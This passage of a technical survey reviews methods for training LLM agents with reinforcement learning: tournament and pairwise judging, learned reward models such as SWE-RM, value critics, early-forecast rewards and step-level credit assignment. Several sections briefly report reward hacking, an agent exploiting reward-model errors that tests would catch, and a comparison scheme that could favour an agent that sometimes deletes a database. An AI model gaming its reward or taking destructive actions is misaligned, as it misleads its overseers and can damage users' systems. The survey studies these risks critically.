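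Most of the benefit came from ranking failures. A bonus for passes alone gave 32.0%, and a bonus for both passes and failures gave 33.1%, no better than a bonus for failures alone. Removing both the zone of zero bonus and the flattening curve also gave 32.0%, but differences of about a point are too small to show which parts of the formula matter. Preliminary trials also tested scoring each attempt against a rubric and grading the whole group at once, but neither clearly improved results. Wu and colleagues didn't tune either method, so these trials are only weak evidence that comparing attempts works better.

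The main obstacle to using this method on open-ended work is that the judge saw the reference solution, the patch that fixed the bug, but the agent did not. A developer who wants an agent to do new research has no such solution to show the judge. Someone who knows which file needed changing can easily tell which of two failed attempts was closer to fixing the bug. None of the experiments withheld the reference solution, so nobody knows how much of the gain depended on it.

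The episodes were also short. Wu and colleagues lowered the training limit from 50 steps to 40 because more than 95% of successful attempts finished sooner. In evaluation, attempts by the agent trained with the bonus averaged 28 steps, 18,600 tokens and 18 minutes. The agent's behavior had changed only slightly. For example, it ran tests after editing in 31.1% of attempts, compared with 30.1%.

### How many comparisons a group needs

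Wu and colleagues compared attempts over five rounds, pairing those with similar win records, as chess tournaments do. This cut the number of comparisons for a group of eight failures from 28 to 20. Each training update covered 64 bugs, so it still required up to 1,280 comparisons.

The simplest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to compare every attempt with one shared reference attempt, often called a pivot or anchor. K attempts then need K − 1 comparisons instead of K(K − 1)/2. But two attempts that both beat the reference are never compared with each other, so the results give little information about which is better.

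In a knockout tournament, the strongest attempts face each other. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a seeded version. The judge first compares every other attempt with an anchor, an attempt in which the model always chose its most probable next token. The resulting scores set the draw, with the top seed facing the bottom one. Losers drop out, and attempts are ranked by how far they got, with average scores breaking ties. Without seeding, the two best attempts might meet in the first round, and the loser would rank in the bottom half.

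They trained the same small travel-planning agent with each scheme, in groups of eight. The last column shows how often AI judges then preferred its plans to those of a strong commercial model.

| Scheme | Comparisons for K attempts | K = 8 | K = 16 | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reference | K − 1 | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (similar records meet) | (K/2) × log2 K | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
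| Double elimination, random draw | 2K − 2 | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 2K − 2 | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | K(K − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

Before this training, the agent won 16.4% of the time, and every scheme raised that rate. With 250 test tasks, the sampling error on each win rate is about three points, so the order of the schemes is uncertain. The safest conclusion is that halving the number of comparisons made little difference to the win rate.

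The judge assessed each pair in both orders. GPT-5.5 costs about $0.40 for each episode it reads, so judging all pairs in a group of eight would cost about $45, and the seeded tournament would cost about $22. When an agent takes hours to produce each attempt, judging the attempts may cost less than producing them.

Evidence from chat tasks is less favorable to schemes that use few comparisons. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a small model on its own judgments of single answers. Before training, its win rate on hard prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark was 6.4%. After training, the rate was 5.3% when the judge scored answers one at a time, 6.3% when it compared them with a shared random reference, and 8.5% when it compared all pairs. Judging answers three at a time, which takes 56 judgments for a group of eight, raised the rate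 to 10.1%. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, using the random reference came within a percentage point of comparing all pairs.

Long episodes also create a scheduling problem. Attempts at the same task finish at different times, so a full set of comparisons has to wait for the slowest one. *Reasoning Arena* (2026), which applies to written reasoning rather than agent episodes, avoids most of the wait by immediately comparing each new attempt with the best, median and worst of those already finished. Some attempts then face stronger opponents than others, so a plain count of wins would be unfair. A Bradley-Terry fit corrects for this by raising an attempt's score more for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one.

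### Tournament rewards on open-ended tasks

Zhang and colleagues switched to tournaments because scoring attempts one at a time had stopped working. As an agent improves, its attempts become more alike, and a judge might score all of them between 0.8 and 0.9. When they had the judge score the same attempts repeatedly, its scores for a single attempt varied about as much as its scores for different attempts. GRPO then magnifies this noise when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

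The method keeps only the ranks. The best of K attempts gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them. GRPO's formula then turns these rewards into advantages, which for four attempts are always +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Ranking spreads the rewards apart, but the spread is just as wide when the attempts are equally good and the judge's ranking is arbitrary. The method has no range where the bonus is zero and no limit on the judge's influence, so it needs a judge whose comparisons are much more reliable than its scores.

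The agent was Qwen3-8B, first fine-tuned on examples and then trained with Qwen3-Max as the judge. On travel planning, training with tournaments in groups of 16 raised its win rate from 16.4% to 41.8%. GRPO with attempts scored one at a time left it at 16.4%, and GSPO, a related algorithm, raised it to 17.2%. On research tasks, in which the agent searches the web and writes a report, the win rate was 64.3% with the tournament and 25.2% with each of the two alternatives.

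These gains are large, but some of the gain may have come from extra information given to the judge. The tournament judge received the agent's reasoning and tool calls, while the judge for the two alternatives received only the final answer. Testing the claim about comparisons would require training a third agent on separate scores for each attempt's full record.

The research result also mixes quality with completion. Agents often ran out of context before they produced a report. After fine-tuning, only 32% of attempts ended in a valid answer. This fell to 17% with GRPO, compared with 99% with the tournament. The win rates count only valid answers, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on about 17 reports. Getting the agent to finish is a real improvement, but a program could have checked that without any judge.

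Qwen3-Max was also one of the two judges in the final evaluation (the other was Claude 4 Sonnet), which favors an agent trained to score well with it. Human assessments agreed with the AI judges' in 73.9% of cases, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The tasks were short. In the published example, about a two-day hiking trip, the agent took six steps before tournament training and nine afterward.

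The travel agent's win rate rose with group size, from 20.8% with two attempts per task to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. Doubling the number of attempts is practical when each one has nine steps, but much harder when each one takes a day.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar advantage for long written reports. After the first pass through the training data, its best tournament setting scored 52.3 on a benchmark of research reports, against 46.3 for ordinary pairwise comparison. This gap is slightly inflated because 52.3 is the best result from several settings. *Tournament-GRPO* also points out that with relative rewards, the training curve can't show whether the agent is improving, because the average reward in a ranked group is always one half, however good the attempts are. Developers therefore need a separate test to know when to stop training.

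### Comparing what happened from each point onward

A whole-attempt ranking still gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. *ArenaFlow* (2026) starts with the tournament advantage and passes it down to parts of the attempt. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gets separate signals directly from comparisons, by judging at many points during a group of attempts which one did better from that point on.

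Eight attempts begin in the same situation. At a given step, the method compares every pair of attempts still running on how they perform from that step onward. Each attempt's action at that step gets credit equal to the attempt's wins minus its losses, divided by its number of opponents. An attempt that beats five of seven opponents from step 200 onward gets 3/7, or +0.43, for its action at step 200. If the same attempt started badly, its early actions could still get negative credit.

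An attempt may win from step 200 only because it was already in a better position. Yu therefore uses the same comparisons to train a critic that predicts the winner from the two situations alone, and subtracts the expected result from the actual one. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so if the critic gives an attempt an 80% chance of winning, the expected result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The attempt then gets 0.4 for a win and −1.6 for a loss. This reduces noise without changing the average update, provided that the critic learns from a batch only after the method has computed that batch's advantages.

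The experiments used classic control problems, such as landing a simulated spacecraft or making a simulated robot run. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, but each step covers only a fraction of a second of motion, and the policies are small networks instead of language models. Most experiments used the simulator's own reward to generate the comparisons, so the comparisons contained no errors. The table gives average final rewards over ten training runs, where higher is better.

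| Task | Comparisons at each step | The same, with critic | Reward model fitted to the comparisons | Whole-attempt win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 262 | 258 | 205 | 102 |
| Acrobot | −128 | −86 | −208 | −126 |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 2,564 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 1,310 |

Fitting a reward model first was significantly worse only on LunarLander. The fitted step rewards reproduced 70% of the comparisons there, compared with 99% on HalfCheetah, where the reward model did about as well as the critic method. Yu suggests checking this percentage before deciding whether to fit a reward model. Whole-attempt win rates had the highest average on Hopper, though results varied widely between runs. They did badly on LunarLander.

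A smaller experiment on HalfCheetah, run without a critic, varied both the form of the reward and how credit was assigned to steps. When every step received credit for the whole attempt, the agent learned almost nothing: the final reward was 2 with exact numerical rewards and −39 with comparisons. When each step received credit only for what happened from that step onward, the final rewards were 1,123 and 1,094. Credit assignment therefore mattered far more here than the choice between numbers and comparisons. An algorithm with exact rewards and its own value critic still reached about twice the score of the best comparison-only method that Yu proposes.

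Comparing every pair of eight 1,000-step attempts at every step takes 28,000 comparisons, far too many for a real judge. On HalfCheetah, comparing all pairs at every tenth step kept 99% of the performance without the critic, but only 77% with it. Comparing each attempt with just one other at every step, which takes a similar number of comparisons, kept 81% without the critic and 69% with it.

Comparisons favor frequent wins over a better average, so they can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one action earns 1 in 90% of cases and −20 in the rest, while another always earns 0. Training on comparisons favors the first, although it loses 1.1 on average. GRPO with exact numerical rewards also favored the worse action in all 20 of Yu's test runs, because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty for a disaster whenever one appears in the group. Without the division, all 20 runs favored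 the better action. The same flaw would favor an agent that usually finishes a little faster but sometimes deletes a database.

### Near ties, and a judge that had never seen a crash

Yu also asked two Gemini models to judge written descriptions of LunarLander flights. Their judgments matched the simulator's reward 65% to 66% of the time when they compared two descriptions, and 55% to 57% of the time when they scored each from 0 to 10, counting ties as half right. This agrees in direction with the results from human lawyers, but about half the pairs had tied scores. When the scores differed, the order was right about 61% to 63% of the time, so much of the advantage of comparing may come from forcing the judge to choose where a coarse scale would allow a tie.

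When two flights were nearly equal, every method was close to guessing. Mislabeling such pairs does little harm as long as the group also contains pairs with a clear winner. In a test where a quarter of the labels were wrong, errors concentrated on near ties barely affected the LunarLander score (258, against 262 with no errors). The same share of errors scattered at random reduced the score to 70 without the critic, but the version with the critic still reached 259.

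Early in training there may be few such pairs. Yu trained the lander only on an AI judge's rankings, with an added requirement that was not part of its ordinary reward: to land on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98% of left-against-right pairs. Yet the lander crashed in every episode of all five training runs. Almost every pair the judge compared consisted of two crashes, and the descriptions it was given left out the speed and leg contact that would have distinguished a near landing from a high-speed impact.

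With better descriptions, all five runs learned the new requirement, and 99% of the flights that didn't crash ended on the left. But only 27% of all flights landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons were perfect. The judge was still right on only 53% of pairs of similar crashes.

When an agent rarely succeeds, nearly every pair its judge compares consists of two failures. In Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the judge for software tasks had the correct patch to help it tell them apart. A developer without a correct answer to give the judge should test it on pairs of failures from the untrained agent, because its accuracy at telling good attempts from bad ones is a poor guide to how well it will work at the start of training.

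## Training with learned reward models and value critics

Developers can train a separate model to judge attempts, using past attempts with known results, instead of prompting a general language model to do it. A reward model supplies the reward itself, while a value critic's forecasts serve only as a baseline for a reward that comes from tests or another source.

Errors in a learned reward model encourage reward hacking, and longer training makes this worse. But errors in a value critic mostly make learning slower and noisier, because the real reward still arrives at the end of each episode. This is true only if training gives the real reward enough weight.

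### Scoring a bug fix without running it

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to score a software agent's attempt to fix a bug. Without running any tests, the model reads the whole trajectory and the final code change, then answers yes or no to whether the agent fixed the bug. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so it lies between 0 and 1.

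To train SWE-RM, a reward model that scores attempts at fixing software bugs, two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 produced more than 400,000 attempts of up to 100 steps each, of which about 100,000 were usable. The bugs came from about 170 code repositories, and their tests supplied the labels. SWE-RM therefore depends on tests during training, but can afterward score attempts at similar bugs that have no good tests.

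SWE-RM reads up to 256,000 tokens, while most earlier models of this kind stopped at 32,000. In one of the evaluations, a 32,000-token limit would have covered 12.5% of the attempts, and a 128,000-token limit 99.5%. When Shum and colleagues used the model to pick the best of 32 attempts at each bug, raising its limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens increased the share of correct picks from 67.4% to 74.4%. Agent episodes of 500,000 tokens would still exceed the higher limit.

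For reinforcement learning, they combined the score with the test result:

- an attempt that passes the tests gets 1 + score
- an attempt that finishes but fails gets the score alone
- an attempt that never finishes gets the score − 0.5

A failed attempt can at best score as high as a passing one. This still gives the model far more influence than the judge had in Behavioral Self-Rewarding, where a failed attempt could earn at most 0.15.

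The agent was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which made 16 attempts per bug of up to 100 steps each. After training, it solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified with the combined reward and 51.8% with tests alone. The three-point gain amounts to 15 bugs out of 500, with one attempt per bug, so chance could explain much of it. But the combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks:

| Reward during training | SWE-bench-Live Lite | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
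|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone on these four. On SWE-bench Verified, it led to faster progress at first but fell behind the combined reward later in training. A plausible reason is that the agent increasingly exploited errors that tests would have caught.

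### Why choosing the best attempt is an incomplete test

Researchers commonly evaluate a reward model by having it choose among several attempts and counting how often its choice is correct. Shum and colleagues found two reward models that did about equally well by this measure, raising the success rate by 4.7 points (model A) and 4.5 points (model B). An agent trained on A's scores improved steadily, but training on B's scores became unstable and collapsed.

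A reward model used to select the best of several attempts only has to give a correct attempt the highest score. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and the model scores one of them 0.9, the other 0.1, and the six failures between 0.2 and 0.8. Selecting the highest-scoring attempt still yields a correct one. In reinforcement learning, however, all eight scores affect the policy. The second correct attempt has the lowest reward in the group, so training makes its actions less likely, while several failures get a positive advantage.

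Shum and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, measured by AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while model A had 0.764 and model B had 0.669. Calibration means that the scores work as probabilities, so about 70% of attempts scored 0.7 succeed. To measure it, they sort the scores into ten ranges and calculate the gap between the average score and the success rate in each range. The average gap, weighted by the number of attempts, was 0.077 for A and 0.210 for B.

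The experiment doesn't show which difference in the training data mattered. Both models learned from 20,000 attempts, but A's examples came from several agents and several sources of bugs, with two successes for every failure. B's examples came from a single source of bugs and only from agents other than the one B would later score, with four failures for every success.

Calibration may also not matter much by itself. Training in groups uses only relative scores, so adding 0.2 to every score in a group, or halving all the gaps between them, would hurt calibration without affecting training. Calibration matters more when developers add the score to a test reward, because the score's size then determines how much it counts.

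Discrimination can be misleading too. Shum and colleagues calculate it over attempts at all 500 bugs together, so a model can do better on it just by giving higher scores to attempts at easy bugs. A more relevant test would be how accurately the model picks the better of two attempts at the same task.

The average calibration gap fell from 0.481 with 500 training examples to 0.067 with 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 examples, giving the reward model more attempts to choose from sometimes made its choices worse, because each additional attempt was another chance for a failure to get a very high score. Reinforcement learning produces many more attempts and pushes the agent toward the highest-scoring ones, so it is even more likely to find such scoring errors.

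### Learning a forecast from a later forecast

Developers can train a value critic by waiting for each episode to end and then moving all the critic's forecasts toward the final reward. Temporal-difference learning instead moves each forecast toward the next one.

Suppose an agent takes three steps and the tests pass, for a reward of 1. Before the three steps, the critic put the chance of success at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. The changes are:

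- step 1: 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2
- step 2: 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3
- step 3: 1 − 0.4 = +0.6

Temporal-difference learning raises the first forecast toward 0.7, lowers the second toward 0.4 and raises the third toward 1. The critic can learn this way before the episode ends, but partly from its own forecasts. If 0.4 was wrong, the second forecast gets worse, and further training can spread the error to earlier steps.

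Generalized advantage estimation turns these changes into advantages for the policy. It adds later changes to each step's own change, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

advantage of a step = its own change + λ × the next change + λ² × the one after that + …

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Step 2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Step 3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

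With λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel out, and each advantage is the final reward minus the forecast before that step. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors don't bias the policy. With λ = 0, each step's advantage depends only on how the forecast changed at that step. Training then discourages step 2 even though the attempt succeeded, which is better if the step really did damage but worse if the critic misjudged a good step. Using later forecasts in place of the actual result is called bootstrapping.

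Bootstrapping becomes riskier as episodes get longer. Only the last change in the critic's forecast contains a real reward, and its weight in the first step's advantage is λ raised to the number of steps separating the two. With λ = 0.95, this weight is 90% in a three-step episode and 4% in a 64-step episode. Critics for language models often make a forecast at every token, so with a fixed λ of 0.95 over 10,000 tokens, the real reward would have practically no weight in the early tokens' advantages.

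### Promise and progress

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on success forecasts, like a value critic, and then uses the model's outputs to score an agent's actions, like a reward model.

The model learns to predict each action's promise, which is the chance of eventual success after the action, and its progress, which is the change in that chance from the previous step. Suppose the true chances of success after two consecutive actions are 0.5 and 0.7. One model predicts 0.6 and 0.8, and another predicts 0.4 and 0.8. Every prediction is off by 0.1, but the first model has the correct increase of 0.2, while the second has an increase of 0.4. The progress term in training penalizes the second model for that error.

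Xi and colleagues tested the model on a simulated shopping site, with episodes of up to six rounds, and on a grid world and a crafting game, with episodes of up to 20. The agent proposed several actions at a time and continued with those the model scored highest. With the widest search, a three-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 76.0% of shopping tasks, compared with 54.5% when it used a model trained to predict the episode's reward at each step and 57.0% when it used one that scored only the outcome. The gain over the step-by-step model was also large in the crafting game (56.7% against 44.3%), but tiny in the grid world (89.8 against 89.1).

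They also compared temporal-difference targets with a method that runs 16 continuations from every step. On the shopping tasks, this method used 1.9 times as many tokens and led to a lower success rate, 70.5%. But it labeled a step as good if any of the 16 continuations succeeded, so a step with only a 10% chance of success would be labeled good 81% of the time. The comparison would have been fairer if each label had recorded the share of continuations that succeeded.

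In reinforcement learning on the grid world and the crafting game, agents improved more steadily with AgentPRM's scores than with those of the other reward models. Xi and colleagues show this only as learning curves. Their agents also had at most 20 rounds, so the results are weak evidence about agents that run for hundreds.

### When a value critic pays for itself

Many open-source developers dropped value critics after DeepSeek's R1 model did well with GRPO. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), these developers objected that critics take up memory, complicate the software and make unreliable forecasts. The study compares GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a value critic alongside the policy and computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation. The study covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

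The main variable is the batch size, which is the number of attempts behind each update. Averaging over more attempts reduces noise, but it can't correct a bias that the critic introduces. Wei and colleagues measure how closely an estimated update points in the right direction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is unrelated. With B attempts, this is approximately

c / √(1 + v/B)

Here v is the noise and c is the closeness reached with unlimited attempts. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and v = 4,000, while PPO has c = 0.8 and v = 1,000. With 128 attempts per update, PPO reaches a closeness of 0.27 and GRPO 0.18. With 16,384 attempts, GRPO reaches 0.90 and PPO 0.78. The two are equal at about 4,300 attempts. Noise tends to build up with episode length, so longer episodes should raise this crossover point. If both noise values were ten times as large, it would be about 43,000 attempts.

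Experiments on simulated control tasks followed this pattern. On Pendulum, where the agent has to balance a pole, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to take a lasting lead over a heavily bootstrapped PPO when episodes had 5 steps, 256 when they had 25 steps, and 65,536 when they had 200. On the 200-step version of HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, PPO with less bootstrapping was still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 attempts per update.

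The most relevant experiment trained a four-billion-parameter agent on command-line tasks, with hidden tests as the reward. Episodes averaged 26 to 30 turns, with a limit of 64. Wei and colleagues raised λ for longer episodes to limit bootstrapping, so that the final reward always kept a minimum weight in the first advantage. The table gives average scores on two benchmarks after 200 updates. The average before training was 18.0.

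| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, final reward weighted at least 14% | PPO, at least 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO with 128 attempts per update performed slightly better than GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Training the critic beforehand took about 50 more GPU-hours, but PPO's total of about 141 was still less than half of GRPO's. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods performed equally well, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute.

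Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain. The critic also had the advantage of seeing the hidden tests and the target state, which developers of open-ended tasks can't provide. On mathematics problems, withholding the reference answer and solution from the critic changed average benchmark scores by at most 0.3 points, but Wei and colleagues didn't report the same check for command-line tasks.

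Results on the control tasks suggest that a critic can be useful without assigning credit precisely. PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, did almost exactly as well as PPO with light bootstrapping. PPO with heavy bootstrapping did worse at large batch sizes.

The small-batch results matter most for tasks that last hours. Two hundred updates with 128 attempts each require 25,600 attempts, or about 154,000 agent-hours if each attempt takes six hours. Batches of 2,048 would require almost 2.5 million agent-hours. Few developers could afford the batch sizes at which GRPO catches up, so the case for a critic probably gets stronger as attempts become more expensive.

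### A critic for a 122-billion-parameter agent

Experiments with small models can't show whether critics remain stable at larger scale. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train a model with 122 billion parameters, and a critic of the same size, on command-line tasks that can take 300 or more tool calls. The reward was the number of checks the agent passed in each task's tests. The model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

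The agent made only one attempt per task, so there was no group average to use as a baseline, and the critic provided the only one. Yang and colleagues trained the critic before the policy began to learn, then gave it a learning rate 30 times the policy's. They also had to ensure that the training software processed exactly the tokens the agent had produced.

This is good evidence that a very large critic can be stable over hundreds of turns, but weaker evidence that the critic caused the gain, because an earlier set of runs with a pass-or-fail reward never beat the starting model. Yang and colleagues also warn that a well-calibrated critic doesn't guarantee a better policy. Their system starts more attempts than it needs and cancels the slowest, which saves time but may teach the agent less about the tasks that take longest.

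The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives another practical reason to use a critic. Software for long agent runs often compresses the agent's context or hands work to sub-agents, which splits one session into several training samples. These samples share a final result but begin from different situations, so a group average is hard to define. A critic can predict the result from each situation separately.

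The KAT-Coder developers also give their critic information the agent lacks, including test outcomes and final rewards. This can reduce noise, and Wei and colleagues point out that it is safe if the information doesn't depend on the action the critic is helping to assess. A reference solution meets this condition, but the attempt's own final reward doesn't. In the extreme case, a critic given the final result predicts it perfectly at every step, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

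Compute and instability are therefore no longer general reasons to avoid critics. Compute is still a good reason when attempts take little of it to produce and batches are large. In Wei and colleagues' command-line runs, producing attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, which limits how much a critic can add to the total.

### Forecasting the result at step 40

A good forecast could also remove the need to finish an attempt. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stops coding agents partway and uses a forecast of the final result as the reward. An AI judge makes the forecast using a scoring guide for each task, so the method uses neither a trained reward model nor a value critic.

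GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the guides using earlier attempts at the same training tasks and their test results. A guide might give credit for reproducing the bug or for abandoning a wrong explanation. During training, a cheaper model scored attempts in groups of eight, after at most 40 steps. In the comparison run, agents worked until the end of the task, which took about 60 steps on average, and the reward came from the tests.

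The nine-billion-parameter agent solved 51.6% of test bugs after training with early forecasts and 49.7% after training with full attempts, up from 44.5% before training. Early forecasts used 52.7% fewer tokens during training. That figure includes the judge's tokens but not those used for the earlier attempts or the guides, and Yao and colleagues didn't measure how much time was saved. The 1.9-point difference is small, and the published margins of error don't cover variation between training runs, so the safer conclusion is that early stopping roughly halved the tokens without making the agent worse.

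Part of the saving came from groups of attempts that would otherwise have given the agent nothing to learn from. With test results, 34.3% of groups had identical rewards, whereas with the judge, only 9.9% had too little difference between attempts.

When two attempts had different test results, the early scores favored the better one only 60.9% of the time. Even a forecaster that knew each attempt's true chance of success would often favor the one that turned out worse. If one unfinished attempt has a 60% chance of success and another has 40%, the first will be the successful one in only 69% of the cases where their results differ.

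Forecasts can also be used to choose which attempts to finish. On bugs attempted by Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model, the method compared partial attempts after 20 steps and completed only the most promising. It solved 64.8% of the bugs using 4.0 million tokens per bug. The best competing method read eight finished attempts and solved 63.4% using 26 million tokens per bug. With Qwen 3.6 27B, the reduction in tokens was much smaller, as the method needed 74% of the best competing method's tokens to match its result.

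Yao and colleagues think early forecasts work because agents fix small mistakes but rarely give up a wrong theory about a bug's cause. If so, forecasts may become less accurate as agents get better at giving up wrong theories. A day-long task also gives agents more time to do so after step 40.

### Whether learned models survive a change of agent

Yao and colleagues also tested two trained models on the same bugs. OpenHands Critic, a value critic from 2025, did about as well as random choice. When it chose among eight Nemotron attempts after 20 to 80 steps, its choices succeeded 57.8% to 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for random choice. On Qwen's attempts, its choices succeeded 63.4% to 64.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for random choice. SWE-RM, which read finished attempts, did better, with success rates of 61.6% for Nemotron and 67.6% for Qwen.

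The results are weak evidence for their suggestion that trained models struggle when the agent or its software differs from those in the training data. SWE-RM, which was trained mainly on Qwen models' attempts, trailed their own method by 6.0 points on Nemotron and 3.8 on Qwen. But it improved on random choice by about the same amount with both, 3.0 points on Nemotron and 3.1 on Qwen. The gap is larger on Nemotron mostly because their method did so well there.

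Shum and colleagues tested more directly how changing the agent affects a reward model. They trained one reward model on attempts by the Qwen agent it would later score and another on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4. When choosing among 32 attempts by the smaller Qwen agent, the first model achieved a success rate of 58.6% and the second 58.2%. For the larger agent, the rates were 71.0% and 70.6%. Changing the agent alone therefore did little harm to a model that scores finished work.

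Neither study isolates the effect of changing the agent's software or shows how well a value critic works with a new agent. A critic is probably more likely to fail than a reward model, because its forecast depends on which agent will finish the task. A clean test would run one critic on the old and new agents' attempts at the same tasks, then repeat the comparison with the same agent running in different software.

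### Advice during the run

Some models called critics read an agent's unfinished attempt and write advice for the agent, rather than supplying a reward or a baseline. The agent's own parameters never change. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with four and eight billion parameters to give advice every five or ten steps, in attempts of up to 150 steps. The advice points out errors, such as repeating a failed command, and suggests a direction without giving the exact commands.

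The critics first learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.6. For the smaller critic, an AI judge then picked the best and worst of ten pieces of advice written at the same point in an attempt, and it learned from these pairs. Comparing two pieces of advice is much easier than ranking whole episodes, because the texts are short and respond to the same situation.

The trained critics raised the success rates of six larger agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points. They can also lower costs by helping an agent finish sooner. For GPT-OSS-20B, the cost per bug fell from $0.07 to $0.03, including the cost of running the critic. However, the agent learns nothing, so developers have to keep running the critic.

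Advice also can't supply abilities that an agent lacks. In *Opera* (2026), which tests another advising critic, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro. But it solved none of the long engineering tasks in DeepSWE, with or without a critic.

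## Dividing one final result among an agent's steps

A value critic divides the final result among an agent's steps, but it is a second model that developers have to train, so many researchers have looked for ways to do without it. Zhang's survey counts 56 credit assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 31 are for agents or for a mix of agents and reasoning.

The methods in this section start from one final result and need neither a trained critic nor hand-set milestones. Most keep GRPO's comparison of whole attempts and adjust it for each step. The adjustment can be based on other attempts that reached the same situation, the model's own assessment of the step when given the result, or how much the step raised the probability of the right answer.

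### Different choices in the same situation

An agent often encounters the same situation in different attempts at a task. On a shopping site, for example, it may reach the same page of search results in several attempts and then click on different things. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that groups all the actions taken in the same situation across attempts and compares what followed.

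To do so, GiGPO takes the final reward and shrinks it by a fixed factor for every step between the action and the reward. The step advantage is this discounted reward minus the average for all actions in the same situation. The full formula is

advantage of an action = advantage of the whole attempt + ω × step advantage

with ω set to 1. One version also divides both advantages by their standard deviations.

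Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with two attempts at a shopping task. In one, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In the other, it clicks "next page" on the same results and never finds the item. The table shows the calculation for both attempts, using a factor of 0.95 per step and no division by standard deviations.

| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Step advantage | Whole attempt | Total |
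|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| Wrong item | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

The right click ranks above the wrong one, but only because the wrong click delayed success by two steps. Training still encourages the wrong click because the agent recovered from it. GiGPO would discourage the wrong click only if other attempts made it and then failed.

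Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in two simulated environments. ALFWorld describes household tasks in text, such as heating an object and putting it away, and allows 50 steps per task. WebShop simulates a shop with 1.1 million products and allows 15 steps. When trained with the version of the method that doesn't divide by standard deviations, the larger model succeeded on 90.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% after GRPO, and on 75.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.1%. The smaller model gained about as much. These results are averages over three runs. The extra calculation took about half a second per six-minute update.

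GiGPO gives the step advantage the same weight everywhere. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or GACA for short, changes the weight from step to step:

advantage = (1 − w) × whole-attempt advantage + w × step advantage

w = 0.5 + 0.25 × c, up to a maximum of 1

Here c measures how surprising the agent's response was. It is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, divided by the average for the whole attempt. The idea is that an improbable response marks a point where the agent could easily have done something else, so comparing actions is more useful there. Suppose an attempt did well overall (+1), but one of its actions did worse than the alternatives in the same situation (−1). The action gets −1 if the response was twice as surprising as average (w = 1), but −0.25 if it was half as surprising (w = 0.625).

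With GACA, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, about ten points above the figure Feng and colleagues reported for GiGPO. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in training. GACA's developers trained for 300 updates and reported the checkpoint that did best on the evaluation tasks. After 150 updates, the same number as GiGPO, their model reached 92.2%. A later implementation of GiGPO reached 90.2% when the agent could see its last two steps, as in GACA, and 93.3% when it could see its last four.

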